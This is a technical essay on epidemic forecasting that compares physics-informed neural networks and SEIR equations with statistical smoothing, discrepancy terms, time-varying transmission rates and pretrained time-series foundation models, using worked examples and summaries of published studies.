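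These assumptions are more generic than the SEIR equations. They contain no population size, infectious period or immunity, and they suit any series that changes slowly. A spline therefore can't predict, rightly or wrongly, that an epidemic will peak because susceptible people are running out. Almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough period, so assuming a straight line adds little bias over that period.

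Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of the link in *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*. For linear equations, regression with an equation loss is a form of kernel regression, a standard method that predicts from weighted combinations of the observations, and the equation determines those weights. Their upper bound on the error includes a term equal to the weight on the equation loss times the total squared residual of the true curve, which is zero only when the equation is right.

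They work through the equation dx/dt = 0, which requires the curve to be constant. If the true curve is constant, the mean squared error shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of observations. If it is not, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3), the best rate any method can guarantee without the equation. Eight times as much data therefore cuts the error by a factor of about eight when the equation is right and about four when it is wrong. In simulations with 10 to 10,000 observations, the fitted exponents were −1.02 for a constant curve and −0.77 for one with a slight V shape. *Physics-informed kernel learning* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024) turns the theory into a practical estimator that can be faster and more accurate than a PINN, so the statistical benefit of an equation loss does not require a neural network.

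In this theory, a wrong equation does little harm in the long run as long as the modeller lowers its weight as data accumulate, by an amount that depends on how wrong the equation is. The result applies only to new points from the same range as the old ones, and a forecast always lies outside that range.

### Beyond the last observation

If collocation points cover the forecast period, only the equation loss acts there. Whatever values the curve takes on the observed days, the later values can be chosen one day at a time to make every remaining residual zero. For example, if the residuals are second differences, each new value is 2x_n − x_{n−1}, where x_n and x_{n−1} are the two values before it. The lowest possible equation loss in the forecast period is therefore zero, whether λ is 0.01 or 100. If training succeeds, λ can affect only the state from which the forecast starts and the estimated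 rates.

A low equation loss doesn't rule out a wrong equation, but McShannon and Dietrich recovered the assumed coefficient from trained networks. They trained some networks on a fluid flow with a Reynolds number (a measure of how strongly inertia outweighs friction) of 150, but labelled them as 100. The recovered values were 149 to 152. The method can detect a mislabelled network, but it can't show whether 150 is right for the real fluid.

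A small example shows how much a wrong equation can matter. Suppose daily cases grow at a rate of 0.10 per day on day 0, and the rate falls by 0.005 each day because people gradually reduce their contacts. It reaches 0.03 on day 14, zero on day 20 and −0.04 on day 28. The modeller has counts for days 0 to 14 and assumes constant growth:

d(log cases)/dt = r.

The fitted r is 0.065, the average growth rate over the two weeks. The equation therefore predicts that cases will grow by a factor of e^(14 × 0.065) = e^0.91, or about 2.5, over the next 14 days. The true growth rate averages −0.005 over those days, so cases fall to e^(−0.07), or about 0.93, of their day-14 level. If growth instead stayed at 0.065 throughout, the fit would give the same r and the equation would be right. The table assumes 1,000 cases on day 14.

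| Forecast for day 28 | Cases | If growth keeps falling (truth: 932) | If growth stays at 0.065 (truth: 2,484) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-growth equation | 2,484 | 2.7 times too high | exact |
| Persistence baseline | 1,000 | 7% too high | 2.5 times too low |

The constant-growth equation is more accurate than persistence on the logarithmic scale when average growth over the forecast period is more than half the fitted rate, here 0.0325 per day. An equation can therefore be noticeably wrong and still be worth using. But the constant-growth equation is much less accurate than persistence when growth stops or reverses, which is when a health department most needs a good forecast.

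Tuning λ barely changes the forecast. With a tiny λ, the fitted curve passes through every count, and the best constant r is the curve's average slope on the logarithmic scale, 0.065. With a huge λ, the curve is a straight line on that scale, and its slope is also 0.065. Values in between give the same rate because the true growth rate falls steadily. Raising λ changes only the fitted level on day 14, from correct to 8% too high, so the day-28 forecast is always 2.7 to 2.9 times the true value.

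The logarithm of a forecast h days ahead is too high by 0.035h + 0.0025h². The first term arises because the fitted growth rate of 0.065 is an average over the past two weeks, while growth on day 14 is only 0.03. The second arises because growth keeps falling after day 14. For a forecast 14 days ahead, each term equals 0.49. Knowing the day-14 growth rate exactly would remove only the first term, so a modeller who knew it would still forecast 1,522 cases, 1.6 times the correct number.

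Estimating that latest rate is also difficult. If each count has 10% random noise, the growth rate calculated from the last two days has a standard deviation of 0.14 per day. An error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides a 14-day forecast by about seven. Most modellers therefore compromise. In the London study, Rama and colleagues fitted all past weeks but gave the latest week twice the weight of the previous week and three times the weight of the week before that. Such weights make the estimated rate more current, but they can't account for changes in transmission after the last observation.

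A good fit to the observed days is misleading. With the same noise, the raw counts are off by 10% on a typical day. A straight line through their logarithms, which rigidly imposes the wrong equation, is off by only about 5.5%, because it averages 15 observations and the true curve bends little in two weeks. But the wrong equation also makes the day-28 forecast almost three times too high.

Otchere and Shields, as well as Doumèche and colleagues, suggest choosing the weight on the equation, λ, by cross-validation, which means testing on observations left out of the fit. If those observations are scattered through the two weeks, the equation scores well because it is accurate over that period. Leaving out the latest days is a better test because it reveals the equation's error, since a fit to days 0 to 7 overshoots day 14 by 28%. Even this test would not produce a λ that fixes the forecast,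 because every λ leads to a constant-growth curve.

A full SEIR model with constant rates can't represent a drop in contacts either. Su and colleagues argue that constant rates can similarly cause systematic bias and worse forecasts of the peak for influenza, whose transmission varies with the season. If the rates vary over time, the modeller needs a rule for how they continue after the last observation.

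### Without collocation points in the forecast period

If the modeller places no collocation points after the last observation, neither the data loss nor the equation loss constrains the forecast. In the linear case, any future values would minimise the objective equally well. A network still produces a curve, because the weights fitted to the past define an output at every time, but the curve's shape far from the data depends on the network's design and training.

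Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DPM*, found that standard PINNs extrapolate poorly on many benchmark problems in physics. Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained networks on four correct equations from time 0 to 0.5 and tested them up to time 1. The networks were almost perfectly accurate within the training period, but their relative error grew exponentially as soon as it ended. Once a network was accurate within the training period, more layers, more points and longer training made no difference. The size of the error depended mainly on the equation. The predicted curve for a diffusion-reaction equation was still nearly right at time 1, but the errors were much larger for Burgers' equation and the Allen–Cahn equation, where the mix of wavelengths in the solution shifts over time.

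A network can remain accurate for a short time because both its curve and the true one are continuous, and it stays accurate longer when the solution changes slowly (*An extrapolation-driven network architecture for physics-informed deep learning*, 2024).

Leaving out the later collocation points stops a wrong equation from constraining an epidemic forecast, but doesn't replace it with anything reliable. The forecast may still be usable a few days ahead. At four weeks it will probably be poor, judging by the California network without equations, which predicted cases much less accurately than the naive forecast.

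### Constants that absorb the error

In the falling-growth example, r has no true value because growth is never constant. The fit still gives 0.065, and more data would make that number more precise. Statisticians call it a pseudo-true value, which is the value that brings a wrong model closest to the truth at the observed points and that the estimate approaches as data accumulate.

Pseudo-true values depend on the period the modeller observes. Days 0 to 7 give a growth rate of 0.0825, and days 7 to 14 give 0.0475. With the latent and infectious periods used earlier for COVID-19, the average of these rates, 0.065, corresponds to a reproduction number of 1.44, whereas the growth rate on day 14 corresponds to 1.19 and the rate on day 28 to 0.77. Because 1.44 is believable for a respiratory disease, the modeller could not spot the mistake from the estimate alone.

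The clearest demonstrations come from the statistics of computer models. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) presents a toy example from O'Hagan's work with Brynjarsdóttir, *Learning about physical parameters*. A machine turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx with a true efficiency β of 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). When O'Hagan fitted the model to efforts between 0.1 and 4, 11 observations gave an estimate of 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, and 91 observations gave 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The extra data reduced the uncertainty but left most of the bias, so the true value went from three standard deviations away from the estimate to more than six. With unlimited data, the estimate would be 0.565 for this range of efforts, 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6.

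O'Hagan's other example looks more like an epidemic. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The model has the right general shape, a rise followed by a decline, but the wrong formula for cooling. He fitted it to 91 observations from three different periods and calculated the time and height of the peak. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Period observed | Estimated peak time | Estimated peak temperature |
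|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 5.00 (0.47) | 19.42 (1.55) |
| 0.2 to 2 | 3.61 (0.13) | 14.75 (0.38) |
| 0.4 to 4 | 2.52 (0.04) | 11.85 (0.08) |
| Truth | 2.24 | 12.17 |

With data from early in the rise, the model predicts a peak that is 60% too high and more than twice as late as the true one. The estimates improve as the observations approach and then pass the peak, but by the time the peak has passed, forecasting it is no longer useful. Even then, the true peak time is seven standard deviations from the estimate.

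Weekly recalibration of an epidemic model works in a similar way. In the London study, the weekly estimates of R0 and the reporting delay had to change to account for the lockdown. Rama and colleagues kept R0 between 1.3 and 3, so these estimates could capture only part of its effect, and the model had to fit falling deaths mainly through a shortage of susceptible people or a different reporting delay.

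### Why the intervals are too narrow

O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, separates uncertainty about a model's inputs, such as its constants and starting values, from structural uncertainty, which concerns the gap between the model's output and reality. SIR-INN, for example, uses the same equations for all thousand sets of constants, so the spread of the resulting curves reflects only uncertainty about the inputs. If the equations are wrong, every curve shares the error, so it does not widen the interval.

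In the falling-growth example with 10% noise, a rigid constant-growth fit typically gives a 90% interval of about 2,170 to 3,310 cases for the underlying day-28 level, based only on uncertainty about the fitted line. The true number is 932. Adding the noise in the day-28 count widens the interval only to about 2,050 to 3,500. The interval based on the fitted line would have to be about five times as wide on the logarithmic scale to include the true value. Collecting four times as many observations over the same 15 days would halve this interval's width on that scale without moving its centre.

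A fit can absorb some of the structural error as extra noise, but not nearly enough to correct this. In the example, the curvature of the true line raises the scatter around the fit only from 10% to about 11%. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) reports the same pattern in blood pressure simulations, where the data came from a model with three constants and the fitted model had only two. As the gap between the models grew, the estimated resistance of the blood vessels became more biased and the fit overestimated the noise by more.

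Structural error may partly explain why SIR-INN's intervals for Italian influenza were too narrow. But the London surrogate's intervals were also too narrow in simulations where its transmission equations were right, so intervals that are too narrow don't prove the equations are wrong.

### Adding a discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed estimating the structural error along with the constants. In their approach,

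observation = model output + discrepancy + noise.

The discrepancy is an unknown function of the inputs, here time. Kennedy and O'Hagan model it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves that favours smooth ones. With this term included, the constants no longer have to account for every systematic difference between model and data. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the differences left after fitting are smooth or correlated.

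Adding a discrepancy term works well for some purposes. In the blood-pressure simulations, it gave intervals that contained the true constants. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) reports a similar result for several simulated patients. Fits without the term systematically underestimated both constants. When the term was included, the intervals contained the true values for every patient, although some were very wide. In O'Hagan's machine example, the term made predictions accurate at an effort of 1.5, well inside the range of the data, and they improved with more observations.

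But the efficiency estimate still missed the true value, and predictions outside the range of the data remained unreliable. O'Hagan attributes both problems to the many combinations of constants and discrepancy that fit the data equally well. For any value of β, some discrepancy curve exactly fills the gap between the model's output and the true values. Even unlimited data would only determine the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy within the observed range, not how much each contributes. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) also calls the Kennedy–O'Hagan model unidentifiable.

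A discrepancy term can improve forecasts only to a limited extent, because a Gaussian process with mean zero returns to zero far from the data, and the central forecast then returns to that of the wrong equation. The forecast intervals widen, but perhaps not enough. In the falling-growth example, the gap between the true log count and the fitted line never exceeds 0.08 on days 0 to 14, but it is 1.06 by day 28. A modeller who judged the likely size of the discrepancy from the first two weeks would consider such a gap almost impossible.

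Outside knowledge about the discrepancy helps. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan knew that the machine loses no work to friction at zero effort and loses more as effort rises. They therefore required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and the slope to be negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. An epidemic modeller might similarly assume that people reduce their contacts as deaths rise, which would make the discrepancy in growth negative. Ma and colleagues put a learned correction inside the equation itself, but any such correction also has to extend past the last observation. O'Hagan notes that extrapolation requires good knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data, and calls this "seriously challenging".

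## The case for statistical smoothing

Statistical smoothing doesn't model transmission, so a forecaster can use it without knowing what the equations leave out, and a wrong infectious period can't affect the forecast. It relies on autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring counts to be alike. Case counts usually change slowly compared with the time between reports, so this week's count is a good guide to next week's, whatever is causing the infections.

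Lauer and colleagues think statistical models may do better when there is a long history of data to learn from, because mechanistic models with many parameters may be more sensitive to misspecification.

Proponents of statistical smoothing also point out that counts reflect reporting as well as transmission. Reports can fall over holidays and rise at the end of a season, when health authorities prepare their final figures. A statistical model can learn a Christmas dip like any other pattern, whereas a modeller using SEIR equations has to add a model of reporting or attribute the dip to a change in the transmission rate. In the influenza forecasting challenges that Lauer and colleagues reviewed in 2020, the two kinds of model performed about equally well, with a slight advantage for the statistical ones.

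Smoothing has assumptions of its own, and the methods differ in what they assume will continue.

### What each method projects forward

Suppose a health department has counted 400, 600, 750 and 850 cases in the last four weeks. Let y_T be the last count and ŷ(h) the forecast for h weeks later.

Simple exponential smoothing projects a level. The textbook section *7.1 Simple exponential smoothing* gives the forecast as

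ŷ(h) = αy_T + α(1−α)y_{T−1} + α(1−α)²y_{T−2} + …

The right-hand side does not contain h, so the forecast is the same for every future week. With α = 1, the forecast is the persistence baseline. With α = 0.5 and the first count as the starting level, the forecast here is 738, well below the last count, because an average of past values lags behind a rising series.

A trend method also projects a slope. It smooths both the level ℓ and the weekly change b, then adds future changes that shrink by a factor φ each week:

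ŷ(h) = ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)b.

The forecast is a straight line when φ = 1. When φ is below 1, the trend is "damped" and the forecast levels off at ℓ + bφ/(1−φ). Forecasters usually keep φ between 0.8 and 0.98, according to *7.2 Trend methods* from the same textbook. If ℓ is the last count and b is the last change, φ = 0.8 gives 930 cases next week and a plateau at 1,250. The same formula applied to the logarithms of the counts projects exponential growth that gradually slows.

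ARIMA models (autoregressive integrated moving average) predict each value from earlier values and earlier forecast errors. The simplest autoregression assumes that a fraction a of the distance from the long-run mean μ survives from one week to the next, so that

ŷ(h) = μ + a^h (y_T − μ).

In this model, a is the correlation between successive counts. With a = 0.9, the last count accounts for 81% of the variance in next week's count (a²) but only 43% of the variance four weeks ahead (a⁸), so autocorrelation is a much better basis for short forecasts than for long ones. An "integrated" model uses the changes between weeks instead of the counts themselves. If the weekly changes follow an autoregression with mean zero, the forecast h weeks ahead is y_T + (a + a² + … + a^h)(y_T − y_{T−1}), which is the damped trend forecast with φ = a.

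A seasonal average forecasts the mean count for the same calendar week in earlier years, so it ignores the current outbreak. Seasonal ARIMA (SARIMA) combines seasonal patterns with recent counts by modelling differences from the previous season, or from the same weekday in the previous week when the data are daily.

A Gaussian process requires a formula for the covariance of any two weeks. A common choice is proportional to exp(−(t−t′)²/2ρ²), so nearby weeks are strongly correlated and distant ones hardly at all. The forecast is

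ŷ(h) = μ + kᵀ(K + s²Id)⁻¹(y − μ),

where y lists the past counts, K holds their covariances with one another, k holds their covariances with the forecast week, and s² is the noise variance. As h grows, the entries of k shrink to zero and the forecast returns to μ. A periodic term in the covariance can add a season.

The table shows these formulas applied to the four counts, with an assumed long-run mean of 300. The Gaussian process has ρ = 2 weeks and a noise standard deviation one tenth of the signal's. In earlier years, the same weeks averaged 700, 650 and 400 cases.

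| Method | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence baseline | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Simple exponential smoothing, α = 0.5 | 738 | 738 | 738 |
| Linear trend, φ = 1 | 950 | 1,050 | 1,250 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 | 930 | 994 | 1,086 |
| Autoregression of counts, a = 0.9 | 795 | 746 | 661 |
| Gaussian process | 800 | 664 | 392 |
| Seasonal average | 700 | 650 | 400 |

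The highest forecast is 36% above the lowest for next week and more than three times the lowest for four weeks ahead. If the wave is about to peak, the Gaussian process and the seasonal average may be close to the true count at four weeks. If the wave keeps rising for another month, a trend method will be close. The four counts aren't enough to tell which will happen.

The autoregression and the Gaussian process forecast an immediate decline, even though cases have risen every week, because both methods pull the forecast back towards 300. They would do so just as strongly in a population where nobody was immune.

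### Statistical and mechanistic forecasts of COVID-19

In *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023) tested the argument on data from six US states during the first year of the pandemic. Every Sunday for 51 weeks, they fitted five models to the previous two months of daily cases and forecast the next two weeks. Three of the models were statistical: SARIMA, a Gaussian process, and Prophet, a widely used program that fits a trend whose slope can change at certain dates.

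The other two, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, were mechanistic and used the renewal equation,

expected new infections on day t = R_t × (w₁I_{t−1} + w₂I_{t−2} + …),

where I_{t−j} is the number of new infections j days earlier and w_j is the share of transmission that takes place j days after infection. The weights w_j come from studies of the disease, and the model estimates R_t from recent counts.

The Gaussian process had the best average score at one and two weeks and in each of the six states, but its two-week advantage over SARIMA and EpiEstim was not statistically significant. Prophet scored worst. The score was the continuous ranked probability score, which the WIS approximates, applied to the logarithms of the counts. Banholzer and colleagues conclude that statistical models were overall at least as accurate as mechanistic ones, which is fair for the Gaussian process and SARIMA but not for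 Prophet.

The statistical models also did better at predicting "hotspots", weeks in which cases rose by more than 25%. Prophet predicted these best, despite having the worst overall score. The Gaussian process and EpiNow2 had good coverage, while the other three models' intervals were too narrow, so the statistical models had no consistent advantage in coverage.

This comparison provides less evidence about SEIR equations than it may seem to. The renewal models re-estimate R_t from the latest data, so they can fit the effect of a lockdown without attributing it to a shortage of susceptible people. EpiEstim then holds R_t at its latest estimate, and a renewal equation with constant R_t soon produces exponential growth or decline, much like a linear trend in log counts. Two such similar projections are unlikely to have very different errors after two weeks. The study tests whether knowing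 the timing of transmission improves on a flexible curve, and over two weeks it apparently adds little.

Two design choices may affect the ranking. Banholzer and colleagues used revised data, so they did not test the models on incomplete recent counts. They also chose the best-scoring version of each model using the same forecasts on which they compared the models, although they found that the choice of version made little difference.

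### Pretrained networks without epidemic equations

Since 2023, exponential smoothing has had much more flexible statistical competitors called time-series foundation models. These are large networks pretrained on many kinds of series, such as energy use, retail sales and web traffic, and a forecaster can apply them to a new series with little or no retraining. Like exponential smoothing, they contain no compartments or transmission rates. Simple exponential smoothing has one smoothing parameter and can only produce a flat line, whereas Amazon's Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) has 120 million parameters and can produce curves that rise, turn and fall.

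Chronos-2 cuts the past series into short segments and uses a transformer to relate them to one another. It can also relate several series, such as counts from neighbouring countries. For each future week it outputs a set of quantiles, which a forecaster can use to form intervals. The developers trained it partly on artificial series that they generated with exponential smoothing, autoregressions and Gaussian processes. Its training data therefore includes many examples of the patterns that each smoother assumes, and it can presumably produce forecasts similar to those of any of them, depending on the recent data.

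Some pretrained forecasters depend on epidemic equations. *Mantis* (2025) was trained only on simulated outbreaks, and *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) builds compartmental patterns into the pretraining. Good results from such networks are therefore evidence for a mechanistic prior.

Early results for general-purpose models were unimpressive. Dey, Chakrabartty and colleagues tested two in *Do we really need Foundation Models for multi-step-ahead Epidemic Forecasting?* and found average performance similar to ARIMA's or marginally better. Newer tests are more favourable, especially beyond the first week.

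The broadest comparison is *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 40 datasets covering eight diseases. The models forecast 7, 14 and 30 days ahead for daily data, 4, 8 and 12 weeks for weekly data, and 6, 12 and 24 months for monthly data. Two foundation models, Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM, had the lowest median errors at all three horizons, and the persistence baseline had the highest. The foundation models' advantage was less consistent on short series with many zeros, where older machine-learning methods such as random forests sometimes did better.

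*EpiCastBench* includes neither exponential smoothing nor ARIMA, so it doesn't show that foundation models beat good smoothers. It also omits mechanistic models and scores only point forecasts. Its persistence baseline is unusually weak because 19 of the 40 datasets are daily COVID-19 counts, and many health services report fewer cases at weekends. A forecast that repeats Sunday's count for a month can therefore be badly wrong even if the epidemic is stable. Repeating each weekday's most recent count would have been a stronger baseline.

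Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) included ARIMA in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*. They forecast influenza-like illness in ten US regions using about 20 years of weekly data and held back the latest years for testing. The table shows the mean squared error.

| Model | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 1.981 |
| Chronos-T5-base (general pretraining) | 0.151 | 1.247 |
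| PatchTST (trained on influenza-like illness only) | 0.129 | 0.722 |
| PatchTST pretrained on influenza hospital admissions | 0.124 | 0.678 |
| MultiFoundationCore (combines several pretrained models) | 0.118 | 0.627 |

At one week, ARIMA is nearly as accurate as the much larger networks. The best model's typical error, measured by the square root of these figures, is only 10% smaller than ARIMA's at one week, but 44% smaller at four weeks. None of these networks contains transmission equations, so ARIMA's weakness at four weeks is not evidence that a forecaster needs them.

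Most of the improvement over ARIMA doesn't depend on pretraining. PatchTST, a transformer trained only on past influenza-like illness data, cuts the four-week error from 1.981 to 0.722, and pretraining on hospital admissions lowers it only to 0.678. Long records of the same disease seem to matter more than training on other series. The comparison lacks a seasonal average, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from learning when influenza usually peaks, and its best model is Jafari and colleagues' own.

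The most direct challenge to mechanistic models is Ansari and colleagues' comparison of Chronos-2 with the ensemble forecast of RespiCast, a European project that combines forecasts from mechanistic and statistical teams. They used 67 forecast dates between October 2024 and January 2026 and data on respiratory infections and influenza-like illness from 31 countries. Without any training on this task, Chronos-2 was competitive with the ensemble one week ahead and had a significantly better WIS at longer horizons, where compartmental equations should help most. Forecasting the countries jointly improved its results further. But the ensemble's teams forecast in real time, while Ansari and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, ran Chronos-2 afterwards, so any revisions in the data they used would have worked in its favour.

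Another weakness of public benchmarks is that their test data may have been used to pretrain the model. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a review of 401 datasets used to evaluate foundation models, of which only about 6% were absent from every model's training data. To avoid this problem, they simulated 7,200 new series from nine known processes, none of them an epidemic model, and forecast 12 steps ahead.

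Google's newest model, TimesFM-3, had the lowest error in 16 of 36 combinations of process and series length, and a classical method had the lowest in the other 20. TimesFM-3 was the safer choice because its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method. The worst ratio was 2.22 for automatically selected ARIMA models and 2.75 for Chronos-2.

Their results also qualify the claim that statistical methods need no knowledge of the process. With only two seasonal cycles of data, an automatic exponential smoothing procedure had 2.7 times the error of repeating last year's values, even though an exponential smoothing model had generated the series. The procedure never selected a seasonal form because it had too little data to estimate one. A health department with two years of counts for a new disease has a similarly short record. With at least four cycles, ARIMA was 21 to 24% more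 accurate than TimesFM-3 on data from a seasonal ARIMA process.

### Turning points, immunity and interventions

The usual objection to smoothing is that it misses turning points. Simple exponential smoothing cannot forecast a peak, and a damped trend can only level off. In the COVID-19 comparison, most models overestimated Arizona's January 2021 peak two weeks ahead and did not anticipate the decline.

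The mechanistic models, however, often overestimated peaks as well. The Gaussian process did particularly well when cases were falling because its forecasts turned down sooner. Its reversion to a mean may explain both the earlier downturns and its tendency to underestimate cases overall. Such reversion can therefore be useful near a peak, but it makes forecasts too low while a wave is still growing.

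More flexible networks can make the opposite mistake and forecast a turn that doesn't happen. In one of Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulations, the series rose along an S-shaped curve and then stayed flat, as cumulative cases do when an outbreak ends. All three foundation models they tested forecast a decline between 25 and 48 steps ahead.

Smoothers also don't model the fall in the number of susceptible people, which is small over a few weeks in a slow epidemic but not in a fast one. Suppose 90% of a population is susceptible, R_t is 1.1, and 1% of people catch the disease each week. After four weeks, 86% are susceptible and R_t has fallen only to 1.05. If instead 80% are susceptible and 3% catch the disease each week, from the same starting R_t, then after four weeks 68% are susceptible and R_t is 0.94, so the epidemic has peaked within the forecast period. A correct SEIR model could predict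 that peak if the modeller had a good estimate of the susceptible share. A smoother could predict it only by chance or from the timing of past seasons.

The hardest limitation to answer is that none of the formulas above contains a contact rate, so a forecaster cannot use them to estimate the effect of an intervention such as closing schools. Banholzer and colleagues describe such forecasts as projections that assume nothing will change, and still recommend mechanistic models for studying vaccines and new variants. They also mention a study of Germany and Poland in which combined human forecasts of COVID-19 cases were more accurate than mechanistic models. This may be because people can allow for restrictions introduced on the day they make the forecast.

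Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues, in *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, argue that pretrained networks can answer some policy questions. They used them to estimate the effects of tighter COVID-19 restrictions in Italy in 2021 and of a 2023 immunisation campaign against respiratory syncytial virus in Paris. In general, an intervention's effect can be estimated by using earlier data to forecast what would have happened without it, then comparing that forecast with the observed counts. This method attributes every other change in the same period, and every forecasting error, to the intervention, and it can evaluate a policy only after someone has tried it.

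Chronos-2 can take planned events as an input, and in a retail example its sales forecasts rose and fell with the promotion schedule that Ansari and colleagues supplied. But it inferred the effect of promotions from earlier ones in the same series, and a country's first lockdown has no earlier example. A modeller using a mechanistic model can put the lockdown directly into the transmission rate, but Lauer and colleagues warn that such forecasts need intense scrutiny because they depend on strong assumptions about both the intervention and how the disease spreads.

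## The case for loosening the equations

A modeller who changes the transmission rate to account for a lockdown is no longer using fixed equations, and many researchers think this is the right direction. They think knowledge of how diseases spread should improve forecasts, but that one set of equations with constant rates is a poor way to supply it. They have tried letting the rates change over time, letting a network learn whatever the equations leave out, and training networks on simulations from many different models. All three approaches can absorb errors that would bias a fixed equation. They also lose some of the constraint that made the equations useful, so the forecaster has to constrain the model in another way.

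### Transmission rates that change over time

Millevoi and colleagues replace the constant transmission rate β in the SIR model with a time-varying rate β(t) and train in two steps. They first fit a network to the observed infections alone, then use the equations to work out which β(t) would have produced the fitted curve. In joint training, which minimizes the data and equation losses together, the equations can pull the curve away from the observed counts. Splitting the steps prevents this, and in their tests it was up to ten times as accurate as joint training.

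The second step has an exact solution. Rearranging the SIR equation for infectious people gives

β(t) = (dI/dt + γI) / (SI).

When β can vary over time, the equation can fit any smooth curve of infections, as long as infections never fall faster than people recover. A lockdown, a new variant or a change of season appears as a change in β(t).

The fit hides errors unrelated to transmission in the same way. If a health service doubles the share of infections it detects over ten days, the growth rate of reported cases is 0.07 per day higher during that time, and β(t) rises as if the disease had become more contagious. A wrong recovery rate doesn't change the fitted curve either. If infections grow at 0.03 per day, βS is 0.23 when the modeller assumes γ = 0.2 and 0.43 when γ = 0.4. The curve is identical in both cases, but R_t is 1.15 in the first and 1.08 in the second.

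To forecast, the modeller also needs future values of β, which the equations do not provide. The falling-growth example shows how much depends on them. Cases stood at 1,000 on day 14, after growth had fallen steadily from 0.10 to 0.03 per day. A time-varying rate can match those two weeks exactly and still leave all of these forecasts open:

| Assumed growth after day 14 | Forecast for day 28 | Equivalent forecast from log counts |
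|---|---|---|
| Returns to its two-week average, 0.065 | 2,484 | Trend with the average past slope |
| Stays at 0.03 | 1,522 | Trend with the latest slope |
| Keeps falling, but each day's fall is about 10% smaller than the last | 1,102 | Curved trend with damping |
| Keeps falling by 0.005 a day | 932 (the truth) | Curved trend without damping |

Each row is a statistical forecast of the growth rate, so we again have to choose between smoothing methods. The last rule is correct in this case but risky in general, because by day 42 it predicts that cases will shrink by more than 10% a day, whether or not people have started meeting again.

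The equations are still useful. Even with β held at its latest value, an SEIR model predicts that an epidemic will slow as fewer people remain susceptible. It also includes delays, which matter most for forecasting deaths. Many of the people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks have already caught it, so an error in the future β has little effect on a two-week forecast of deaths.

### Separate phases with different rates

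*MP-PINN* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) allows less freedom. It divides an outbreak into phases and gives each its own constant β and γ. In principle, each phase corresponds to a policy, such as a lockdown or its relaxation.

The method was tested on COVID-19 data from 21 Italian regions. It was trained on the first 35 days, starting on 5 March 2020, and used to forecast the number of currently infected people for the next 97 days. The model had two phases, and the start of the second was set by hand, "for simplicity", at 30 days after the last observation. The second phase therefore lies entirely in the forecast period, where neither the counts nor the equation loss can determine its rates.

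The rates must come mainly from the ranges the modellers chose. Nguyen and colleagues let the second-phase β vary from almost zero to almost twice its initial estimate, and γ from one to three times its initial estimate. At the midpoints of these ranges, β is unchanged and γ has doubled, so the reproduction number is half its initial value. They call these ranges a strong prior and acknowledge that the later rates are hard to estimate without one.

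The error measure divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the observed value. A score of 0.2 means the forecast is off by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.7 means a factor of about two. Over the first 30 days, a single-phase PINN scored 0.197, against 0.346 for a conventionally fitted SIR model. After that, the single-phase PINN did worse than the SIR model, scoring 0.993 against 0.800, while the two-phase PINN scored 0.683.

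The second phase clearly helped, but the improvement is better evidence for the assumed ranges than for the network. Nguyen and colleagues published in 2024 and could know how the wave had ended, but a forecaster in April 2020 would have had to guess. They also did not include a simple statistical baseline or test whether the SIR model would have done as well with the same assumption.

### Learned corrections to the equations

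When the equations lack an entire process, such as infection from contaminated water, a modeller can add an unknown term:

dI/dt = βSI − γI + g.

Here g is the output of a neural network. Rackauckas and colleagues call equations with such terms universal differential equations. A numerical solver computes the epidemic curve from the equations and the network, and training adjusts the network until the curve matches the data. The curve always satisfies the corrected equation, so the method needs no equation loss or λ. The review *How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology* places such methods near the boundary between estimating parameters and "gray-box" modelling, in which part of the mechanism is unknown.

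Zou, Meng and Karniadakis (2024), in *Correcting model misspecification in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs)*, keep the equation loss and add a second network for the discrepancy. They tested this on physics problems, including fluid flows. For the equation above, the residual becomes

r_I = ρ − g, where ρ = dI/dt − βSI + γI.

A correction that is too flexible can replace the mechanism. If g can take any value at any time, training can set g = ρ for every possible curve. The equation loss is then always zero, so the equations no longer constrain the model, which becomes an ordinary network.

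An obvious safeguard is to penalise large corrections as well, with a weight κ. The penalty at each collocation point is then

λ(ρ − g)² + κg².

For a given ρ, the best correction is g = λρ/(λ + κ), and substituting it leaves a penalty of

λκ/(λ + κ) × ρ².

This is the penalty of an uncorrected PINN with a smaller weight. If λ = 100 and κ = 1, the effective weight is 0.99. A correction that can vary freely over time therefore has the same effect as lowering λ. It also disappears when the forecast begins. With no counts to fit, training can make the penalty zero by setting both ρ and g to zero, which restores the original, wrong equation. A real network produces smooth curves, so some of the correction may persist for a few days, but how much depends on the network's design.

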